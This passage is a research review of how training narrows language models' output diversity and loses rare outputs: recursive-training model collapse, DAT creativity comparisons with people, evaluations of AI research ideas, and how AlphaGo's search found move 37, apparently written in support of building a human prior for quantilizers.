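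The reward is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, for instance to a specification that compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the groups for the specification task, no attempt fully succeeded, so a model trained by ordinary GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward would have learned nothing from them. With partial credit, the model could learn from 88% of those groups. The training also included repair tasks, in which the model saw error messages or criticism of its failed attempts, so partial credit may not be the whole explanation.

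Training length has no consistent effect across these studies. In Zhou's experiment, longer training reduced pass@256 without improving pass@1, whereas ProRL reported that longer training expanded the range of problems its model could solve. The two studies used different starting models and training data, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of length. None of these studies measured pass@k on models like those used for the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

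The losses that matter most for a human prior are of solutions much rarer than any of these experiments could track. If a model produces an exceptional proof once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain it, and a right-or-wrong reward would score it the same as any other correct proof. Training will therefore almost never reinforce such proofs directly. It could still make them more common if the skills behind them also help on easier problems, or if the reward gives credit for partial progress. If they did disappear, a test with 256 attempts would be very unlikely to show it.

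## Models trained repeatedly on their own output

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, but a checker determines which ones to reinforce. Most model-written text on the web has passed no such check, and developers will collect some of it when they gather web pages to train the next model. If each model gives rare outputs too little probability and the next model learns from its text, those outputs could become less likely with each model.

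### Ten generations of a small language model

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then read each block and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on. They ran each experiment five times and published sample outputs from generations 0 to 9.

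One prompt was a passage about who built medieval church towers. Generation 0, which was trained on real articles, continued it with muddled but relevant text about revival architecture. Generation 1 mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

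Shumailov and colleagues call this degradation "model collapse" and divide it into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. The jackrabbits are a symptom of late collapse. Early collapse is harder to notice because the common outputs still look normal.

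The researchers used the first model to score the later models' text. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The later models' tail therefore consisted of new errors, much like the junk that LeBrun and colleagues found in a single generation.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that rare outputs vanish first, because it didn't track any particular rare output. The models also generated text with beam search, which here kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of sampling. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that text produced this way would over-represent the modes even if the model were perfect. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of repeated training from that of favouring probable text in every round.

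### Why finite samples remove the tail

The stronger argument for early collapse is mathematical. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error: models too limited to represent the data, imperfect training, and finite samples, which are enough on their own to eliminate a distribution's tail.

Suppose a kind of output has a probability of 0.001, and a model generates 1,000 outputs. The chance that this kind doesn't appear at all is

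(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model copies the frequencies in this sample perfectly, it gives the missing kind a probability of zero. Each later model is trained only on its predecessor's outputs, so the missing kind never returns. With 1,000 equally common kinds at the start, about 370 would be gone after one round and about 840 after ten.

The losses slow because the surviving kinds become more common. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that a word occurring λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurred 1,000 times is therefore almost certain to survive 100 rounds. A word that occurred once has only about a 2% chance.

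The second calculation uses a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each model draws n numbers from the previous model's curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is by construction in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small:

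expected new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. The tail shrinks much more. If the variance falls to 37% and the mean does not change, numbers more than three original standard deviations from the mean become about 3,800 times rarer, falling from 0.27% to 0.00007% of the total.

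Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows in a few of them. In a typical run with n = 100, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers train one series of models and never see the average of many.

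### What a missing tail does to later training

A truncated tail also makes additional data less useful. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied this with a simple learner that memorizes the answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others. The i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^β, and the synthetic data contain only the k most common items. With T training examples, the learner's error on real items is roughly

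T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second does not, because it reflects the total probability of items that never appear in the synthetic data.

For example, if β is 1.5 and the synthetic data stop at the 1,000th item, the missing items make up about 2.4% of the real distribution. The learner's error cannot fall below that level, and after tens of thousands of examples, more synthetic data hardly help. With real data, a thousand times as many examples would cut the error to a tenth.

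The cutoff can also be unintentional. A generator trained on T₀ real examples will have missed most items with a probability much below 1/T₀, so its cutoff is at about rank T₀^(1/β). If each model learns from the previous one's output, every round adds another error term of about the same size.

Even a small share of real data eventually removes this floor for the simple learner. If the share is 2%, the error stays level for a while and then falls again, as if the learner had only the real examples. Developers would need about 50 times as much data to reach the same error as with entirely real data. They could also try to buy examples from the missing part of the tail, but these must start close to the cutoff. If they come only from much deeper in the tail, the items in between stay missing and the floor remains.

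Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text and on its own continuations of that text. The first generation of synthetic text was useful up to a point, and the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original data helped considerably. The researchers generated the text with top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9. Both settings suppress rare tokens, so they caused some of the loss of rare tokens in the synthetic text. In another test, a model that learned to compute greatest common divisors from an earlier model's answers lost the ability to produce some of the rarer divisors.

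The floor equals the total probability of the missing outputs, so it would be far too low to notice if only a few exceptional ones were missing.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

Most of these results assume that each model learns only from its predecessor's output. In practice, the old data still exist when developers train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data each round with accumulating it, so that every model learns from the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

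They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the previous ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each round. When the stories accumulated, it stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a growing number of synthetic ones. The error still rose, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so this experiment began with synthetic text.)

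They also proved a result for linear regression. If the first model's error is E, then after n rounds

error with replacement = E × n

error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65E

After 100 rounds, replacing the data each round has multiplied the squared error by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by 1.63. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds are run.

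Accumulation also protects the tail in the two simplest examples. A rare output in the original data can't vanish, because it stays in the pool. For the Gaussian, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, or about 98% for n = 100.

But both examples assume that every model reproduces its training data without systematic bias. Suppose instead that each model uses truncated sampling and never produces a certain kind of output. That kind stays in the pool, but its share falls to a tenth of what it was after nine synthetic batches the size of the original. If it was already rare, the average error would barely change.

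Something similar happened in one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, which trained variational autoencoders (another kind of image generator) on photographs of faces. The error rose much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement, but it did rise. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. The researchers counted this as a significant slowing of collapse, which fairly describes the average error. The apparent loss of details is also the clearest sign in their results that uncommon features can disappear while the data accumulate.

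*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes another loss that accumulation may not prevent. Statisticians with thousands of variables often rank the variables and then fit a model only to the top ones. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the ranking can exclude a relevant variable, and later fitting can't recover it. A larger pool of data makes the ranking more precise but doesn't correct a ranking that the synthetic labels have reversed.

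### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Researchers have disagreed about whether models collapse, partly because they define "model collapse" differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and identifies eight definitions. Three concern the average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase, and growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: variance shrinking toward zero, peaks of the real distribution disappearing or blurring together, its tail disappearing, and outputs appearing that are unlike any real data. The eighth is a change in how performance improves with more data, as in Dohmatob and colleagues' work.

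Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, in which perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

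Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error is unlikely, since developers keep their real data, add to it and filter it better over time. This conclusion doesn't cover the loss of real tail data, which is the seventh definition of collapse on their list. They expect that real tail data "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear". They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects any kind of collapse other than a rise in average error. The concession is notable because Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, and both papers generally argue against alarm.

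Their argument about timescales has the same limit. In the model that copies frequencies perfectly, the expected number of rounds before only one kind of output remains is proportional to the number of samples per round. They estimate that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But whatever the sample size, an output expected to appear once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample. More data protects some rare outputs, but still leaves rarer ones at risk.

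### Selection, blurring and losses that a count can hide

Developers often filter synthetic data to keep only the best. Qiao and colleagues proved that this can cause a collapse that accumulating data would otherwise prevent. In their model, a filter keeps the fraction of generated outputs closest to some ideal and adds them to the training pool. The pool's mean moves toward the ideal and its variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in it, because each new batch is narrower than the pool and the original data make up an ever smaller share.

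The researchers had in mind institutions such as hospitals, which can compare synthetic records only with those of their own patients. A hospital that filters records this way discards valid records of patients unlike those it has seen. The researchers propose building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records, and in their tests this reduced the loss of diversity. Their proof assumes a score with a single peak near the starting distribution, but they note that it also describes picking the best of several samples by human preference. The process starts when the next model is trained on the selected outputs and selection is then repeated. A quantilizer doesn't start it, because it selects once from a fixed distribution.

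Filtering can also favour the tail. Shabgahi and colleagues changed the training objective to exclude any token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They tested this in six stages, with the share of real data falling from 100% to about 15%, and report that models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. In a simulation with a Gaussian, however, setting the threshold too low made the variance grow without limit.

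Diffusion models can lose detail even if their training is otherwise perfect. For numerical reasons, they stop removing noise slightly early, which leaves a trace of it in every image. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, worked out where this leads if every round combines a share α of fresh real data with a share 1 − α of the previous model's output. The models converge to the distribution

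α × [B₁ + (1 − α)B₂ + (1 − α)²B₃ + …]

where Bⱼ is the real distribution blurred j times. With α at 0.1, an output has gone through ten rounds of blurring on average, whereas a model that learned only from real data would blur it once.

Blurring erases fine structure first, so two neighbouring peaks may merge long before the overall shape changes. Unlike in the shrinking Gaussian, the probability of a small peak spreads into the space around it instead of moving to the common outputs. The fresh data also stop the process at a fixed distance from the real distribution. If each new generation stops closer to the end, with the remaining noise shrinking toward zero, the accumulated blurring disappears in the long run.

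Running many rounds of training to find out whether a rare kind of output survives takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) forecast survival from single rounds instead. They trained many separate models on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measured how often each model produced the rare kind. They combined these measurements with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples for the next training set to calculate the chance that, after six rounds, the most typical examples of the rare kind would have less than half their original share. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, the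 error was 16.4 points.

Counting the outputs labelled as a rare kind can hide the loss of its typical examples. In a test with small pictures of clothing, bags were the rare kind, and the researchers added noise to some of the synthetic images before retraining. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the real bags less typical. Similarly, a model could keep producing proofs that a classifier labels as Euler's while fewer and fewer are good examples of his argument. The datasets in the two-dimensional tests had only 128 examples, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about large models.

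### How much training data is synthetic

The risk to real models depends on the synthetic share of their training data, and the evidence on that share in this literature is indirect and mostly old. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth of what all people produce. That figure is nearly three years old and covers one company. It also isn't a measure of the synthetic share of the web, because people publish only some of what OpenAI's models write and only some of what people say or write.

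Dohmatob and colleagues cite evidence of AI-generated images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, but don't say what share of the images are AI-generated. Shabgahi and colleagues cite a 2022 projection by the research firm Gartner that most new data available for training could be machine-generated by 2030. None of these figures measures the share of machine-generated data in a current frontier model's training set, which may differ greatly from the share on the web because developers filter what they collect.

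Schaeffer and colleagues expect the share of real data to keep falling, but leave open whether it will approach zero. They also note that the leading companies already hold large collections of human text. A developer building a model to imitate human researchers could therefore train it mainly on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. This would avoid most model-generated text but leave out recent research.

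Deliberate use of synthetic data is easier to document. Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their diversity when they learned from text written by two other models. But training one model on another's output doesn't necessarily create a loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing over time, as long as its sources are stable. A model trained by a fixed teacher will also lack the outputs that the teacher has lost, but the losses grow only if later models keep learning from one another's output. For current language models, a single narrow teacher is therefore a better-documented threat to rare outputs than a long chain of generations.

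## Creativity tests and research ideas compared with the best humans

Most of the experiments above compare a model with its training data or an earlier version of itself. A human prior for research must also include what the best people do, and the largest comparisons between models and top human performers come from creativity tests. Models released up to about 2025 matched the average person on these tests but rarely reached the highest human scores. Some newer models may reach those scores, but they use much the same words each time.

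### How the Divergent Association Task works

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, the psychologist Jay Olson, who developed the test, says a highly creative person might choose words such as "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane". A person of average creativity might choose more closely related words, such as "cat", "dog" and "hamster".

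A program scores the list using GloVe, a system that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) according to which other words occur near it in web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is therefore close to 1 for related words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The program usually takes the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, and calculates

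score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs

An average cosine of 0.21 gives a score of 79. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100. The test needs no human raters, so researchers can give it to very large numbers of people and models.

### Similar averages and different tails

Wang, Huang, Shen and Uzzi published one of the largest comparisons of human and model creativity in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that it covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses. According to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the HKU Bulletin, the magazine of the University of Hong Kong, where two of the researchers work, people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' from about 70 to 85. The article doesn't name the models, but they date from 2025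 or earlier, because the study first appeared online that year.

Two groups with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they score very high. If human and model scores both followed bell curves centred on 79, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 2.5, about 5% of people would score above 90 but only one model response in 185,000 would. These standard deviations are illustrative, and real human scores stretch further below the average than above it. Still, an earlier version of the paper, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, also reports that people did better than models at the top of the distribution. An advantage of the models' narrow range was that they hardly ever gave a very poor list.

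*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. The main comparison used nine models, nearly all from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and the open models Pythia, StableLM, RedPajama and Vicuna. A second comparison covered a wider set released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but the top-scoring half of the people had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead.

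This comparison favours the people, because the researchers selected them for high scores but used each model's average over all its lists. The best tenth of GPT-4's lists would also beat GPT-4's average. A fairer test would compare the top tenth of people with the top tenth of a model's lists.

Results for newer models allow a rough version of that test. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 91.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a margin of error that implies a standard deviation of about 2. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.9 and a standard deviation of 6.6 for 26,585 people. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the top tenth of people average about 92 and the top tenth of GPT-5.4's lists average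 about 95.

But the two studies differ on how well the models do. Zhuo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, along with four smaller or older OpenAI models, and their regression implies that the five averaged 76.8, below the human average. In Schapiro and colleagues' results, the same five models average 84.5. The gap of nearly eight points is larger than the standard deviation among people. Temperature may explain some of it, since Schapiro and colleagues used settings from 1 to 2 while Zhuo and colleagues used the default. It is therefore unclear whether the best people still beat every model on this test.

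Results for older models give a direct estimate of the ratio of m to h, the rates at which models and people produce work of a given quality. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, on the DAT and on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Only 0.28% of the models' responses reached the level of the top 10% of human responses, so the models reached that level about one thirty-sixth as often as people did. The models had not improved over the previous 18 to 24 months.

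Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a smaller gap in creative writing. Stories by language models passed the individual checks of a creative-writing test between a tenth and a third as often as stories by professional writers. Both studies used a standard far below exceptional research, and neither tested any model from 2026.

### High scores from the same few words

The DAT scores each list separately, so a model that had memorized one excellent list could repeat it and score high every time. Counting words across many lists better shows how much of the human range a model covers. The table shows some of the most repeated words.

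| Who wrote the lists | Repeated word | Share of lists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | car | 1.4% | Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | microscope | 70% | Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | ocean | over 90% | Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | quasar | 39 of 40 | Schapiro and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | justice | 40 of 40 | Schapiro and colleagues |

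GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, yet nearly all its lists contained the same unusual word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating "justice" even at a temperature of 2. Pooling the lists from several models doesn't restore the variety. Wang and colleagues found 577 different words in a random sample of 1,000 from the human lists, but only 181 in 1,000 words from the models' lists.

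A high score may not require much imagination. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that builds a word list greedily, using the distances between word vectors. It scored 94.1, well above the averages they report for people (78.4) and language models (81.1). A language model could have learned a similar procedure, or a list of words that work well.

GPT-5.4 still produces lists of rare quality, as the DAT measures it, and may produce top-scoring lists more often than people do, but it has lost most of the kinds of list that people write.

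Post-training causes much of this narrowing. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five base models, as a text to complete, and to their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400. A developer who wanted a human prior could therefore keep much more variety by starting from a base model. The base models' average score was also close to the human average. But none of these studies reports how often a base model matches the best human lists, which we need to know to judge the proposal.

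### One person or many people

Each person in these studies wrote one list, while each model wrote dozens or hundreds. If someone took the test 500 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, they would probably repeat favourite words too, so a model's repetition is weak evidence that it is less creative than a person.

A human prior, however, has to represent many researchers, so the right comparison is a large group of people. An approximate quantilizer that draws 1,000 research plans needs roughly the variety that 1,000 researchers would produce, and a model that keeps answering like one gifted person doesn't provide it.

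Users can recover some variety by changing the temperature or the prompt. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4's average DAT score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores, and it repeated words less often. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher when told to vary the words' etymology, and lower when told to use opposites, which tend to be closely related in meaning. A single score under the default prompt therefore doesn't measure the best a model can do.

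In the preprint of Wang and colleagues' study, telling models to answer as a creative genius, such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, significantly lowered their scores. Repeatedly telling them to be more creative led them to produce fake solutions. This counts against the suggestion in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a prompt describing an extremely capable person should raise the level of a model's output. The evidence comes from a word game and from models that are now old, and a famous scientist's name might help more in a prompt about that scientist's own field. Developers would still have to test such prompts.

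### Answers from different companies' models

In a paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, Wenger and Kenett tested whether language models from different companies differ as much as people do. They gave several creativity tasks to a broad range of models and to people recruited online, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's. Neuroscience News reports that the pattern held for the Gemini, GPT and Llama families. Changing the prompt did not eliminate it. A group of models is therefore a poor substitute for a group of people, even if each model counts as only one person.

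Jiang and colleagues had found something similar in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots. Models repeated themselves, and different models gave similar answers. Schapiro and colleagues compared the repetition scores with scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that more capable models tended to repeat themselves more (a correlation of −0.59 between ability and diversity).

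To look for a trend over time, Patel and colleagues tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection and listed unusual uses for each of ten objects. Another model turned every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods. Within each period, they measured how far apart the vectors were when models from different companies answered the same prompt.

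For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance fell over time in every repetition.

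The distances don't show that the models are becoming less creative, which is what Patel and colleagues suggest. Two answers can become more similar because both have improved, or because both companies now prefer the same layout. The researchers turned each whole list of uses into a single vector, so similarities in length and format could count as similarities in ideas. One answer per prompt also reveals little about a model's rare answers.

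The trend shows that the problem of similar answers persists in newer models. A developer can't count on sampling from several companies' models to recover approaches that one model rarely uses.

### Whether word lists reveal anything about research

Even among people, the link between naming unrelated words and doing creative work is weak. Schapiro and colleagues cite evidence that DAT scores correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at about 0.3 to 0.5. Alternative Uses scores correlate with people's own reports of their creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22, so they account for 3% to 5% of the differences in reported achievement.

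Among language models, the DAT predicted the quality of creative writing quite well, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. It did not significantly predict how varied a model's answers were, or the model's score on LiveIdeaBench, a test in which models propose scientific ideas and other language models judge them. The correlation with LiveIdeaBench scores was 0.23 across 28 models, too few to rule out a modest link.

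The DAT also doesn't measure usefulness, which research ideas need. In a variant called the Conditional DAT, the words must differ from one another but all relate to a given cue. Using this version, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that smaller model families were often the most creative, while advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel words. They suspect that training and alignment cause this shift. But listing ten nouns requires no knowledge of a field or judgement about which problems matter, so scores are not good evidence about research. Experiments with actual research ideas are more relevant.

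### Research ideas before and after testing

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three groups: ideas by experts, ideas by an AI system, and AI ideas that a human expert had ranked. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' ideas.

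The system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, far more than the reviewers saw, but only about 200 (5%) remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. There is no comparable human figure, because nobody asked experts for 4,000 ideas on one topic. Drawing more samples from this model soon produced few new ideas. The results also show that a repetitive model can supply a few dozen ideas that experts consider novel, if the ideas are selected well.

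*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up study, tested whether the ideas worked by having 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or the AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty. This erased the AI ideas' earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers who had seen only the written proposals had therefore overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

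The largest recent study used newer models and a wider range of fields, but did not carry out the ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rate AI ideas derived from their own recent papers, collecting 25,139 sets of ratings. Models that answer directly produced a narrow range of ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range, so the repetition that Si and colleagues found in a 2024 model may overstate the problem for current models.

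No model proposed a null hypothesis without being asked. A null hypothesis states that an effect or difference doesn't exist, for instance that a drug works no better than a placebo. Scientists propose such hypotheses more freely. This is the clearest example in these studies of a kind of research idea that people produce and models leave out. The models may still be able to propose null hypotheses when asked, as they can often give other suppressed answers. But users have to know what kind of idea is missing before they can ask for it, which is easier with null hypotheses than with an approach nobody has thought of.

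Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that null claims became much less common and the range of ideas narrowed after ChatGPT appeared. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the change. If it did, a model trained on recent papers would be imitating research that AI had already made less varied.

The ratings themselves may work against exceptional ideas. Scientists in the study preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they valued an idea's probability of being true more than its novelty. AI judges agreed only weakly with the experts. A model that Evans trained on the human ratings did better, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, but it would also have learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas. (Mathematics partly avoids this difficulty, because a program can check an AI-written proof.)

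Neither Si and colleagues nor Evans measured how often a model's ideas match the best human ones. A sample of 49 human ideas has only a 39% chance of including a one-in-100 idea, and including one would barely change the average rating. To estimate the ratio of m to h for exceptional research, experts would have to carry out many ideas from both models and humans, then wait to see which ones other researchers adopted.

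## Rare results found by search: AlphaGo's move 37 and the mathematical proofs of 2026

It can take years to find out whether a research idea was exceptional, but a game of Go has a winner and a program can check a mathematical proof. AI systems that started from human data have produced exceptional outputs in both fields. Their developers also used a great deal of further training and search, so it is hard to tell how often a model that only imitated human players or mathematicians would have produced such outputs.

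### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so no program can follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network learned to estimate the probability that a human would play each legal move, and its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. A separate "value network" learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

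During a match, AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations. At each position it tried the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the move's probability under the network that imitates humans. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(a) is the number that tried this move. The constant c was 5 in the version that DeepMind described shortly before the match. The second term is an exploration bonus that is proportional to P(a) and shrinks each time the program tries the move. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

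### A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players would hardly ever have played in that position. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from AlphaGo's model of human play, since nobody could count how often people had faced that exact position. So it is the model's rate, m, and the true human rate, h, may have been higher or lower.

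Google gives the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Improbable moves are fairly common as a group. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a player will choose one of them on about 2% of turns, or roughly twice a game. Most of those moves will be blunders, so AlphaGo needed a way to tell that move 37 was not one.

The search also had to try the move in the first place. Suppose its highest-rated move had a value 0.1 above the value the program assumed for an untried move, a difference of five percentage points in the chance of winning. After thousands of simulations the highest-rated move's own bonus is tiny, so the search tries the new move once 5 × P × √N exceeds 0.1. With P at 1 in 10,000, this takes 40,000 simulations. With P at 1 in a million, it would take 400 million.

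A hundredfold cut in probability therefore makes the delay ten thousand times longer, because the bonus grows only with the square root of the number of simulations. At 10,000 simulations a second, AlphaGo would first try the move after four seconds with the higher probability and after 11 hours with the lower one. Each player had two hours for the whole game, plus a minute a move after that. The gap in value and the speed are invented for this example, but the ratio between the two delays doesn't depend on them. With plain sampling, the same cut would make the delay only a hundred times longer.

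One try may not be enough either. If the move looked 0.1 worse than the favourite after each of its first nine tries, the search would try it a tenth time only after 4 million simulations. The value network therefore had to rate the move well almost immediately. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play, and that another training run might never have explored such moves.

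AlphaGo's search also selected much more strongly than a quantilizer would. It chose a move with a prior probability of 0.01%, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have raised that probability to at most 1%.

### Why the weaker network made better proposals

DeepMind's researchers also tried taking P from a network trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo played better with the network that imitated humans, even though the imitating network was the weaker player on its own. The researchers presumed this was because humans choose from a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the narrowing that later studies found in language models.

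A value network judged positions better when it was trained on the stronger network's games than when it was trained on games by the network that imitated humans. AlphaGo therefore played best when it combined varied move proposals with the better value network.

In 2017 DeepMind showed that the human games were unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. To let the search try moves that the network rated as very improbable, its developers mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search during training, with a weight of 25%. With 250 legal moves, the noise contributes an average of 0.1% to each move's probability, however low the network's own estimate. That is ten times the probability of move 37.

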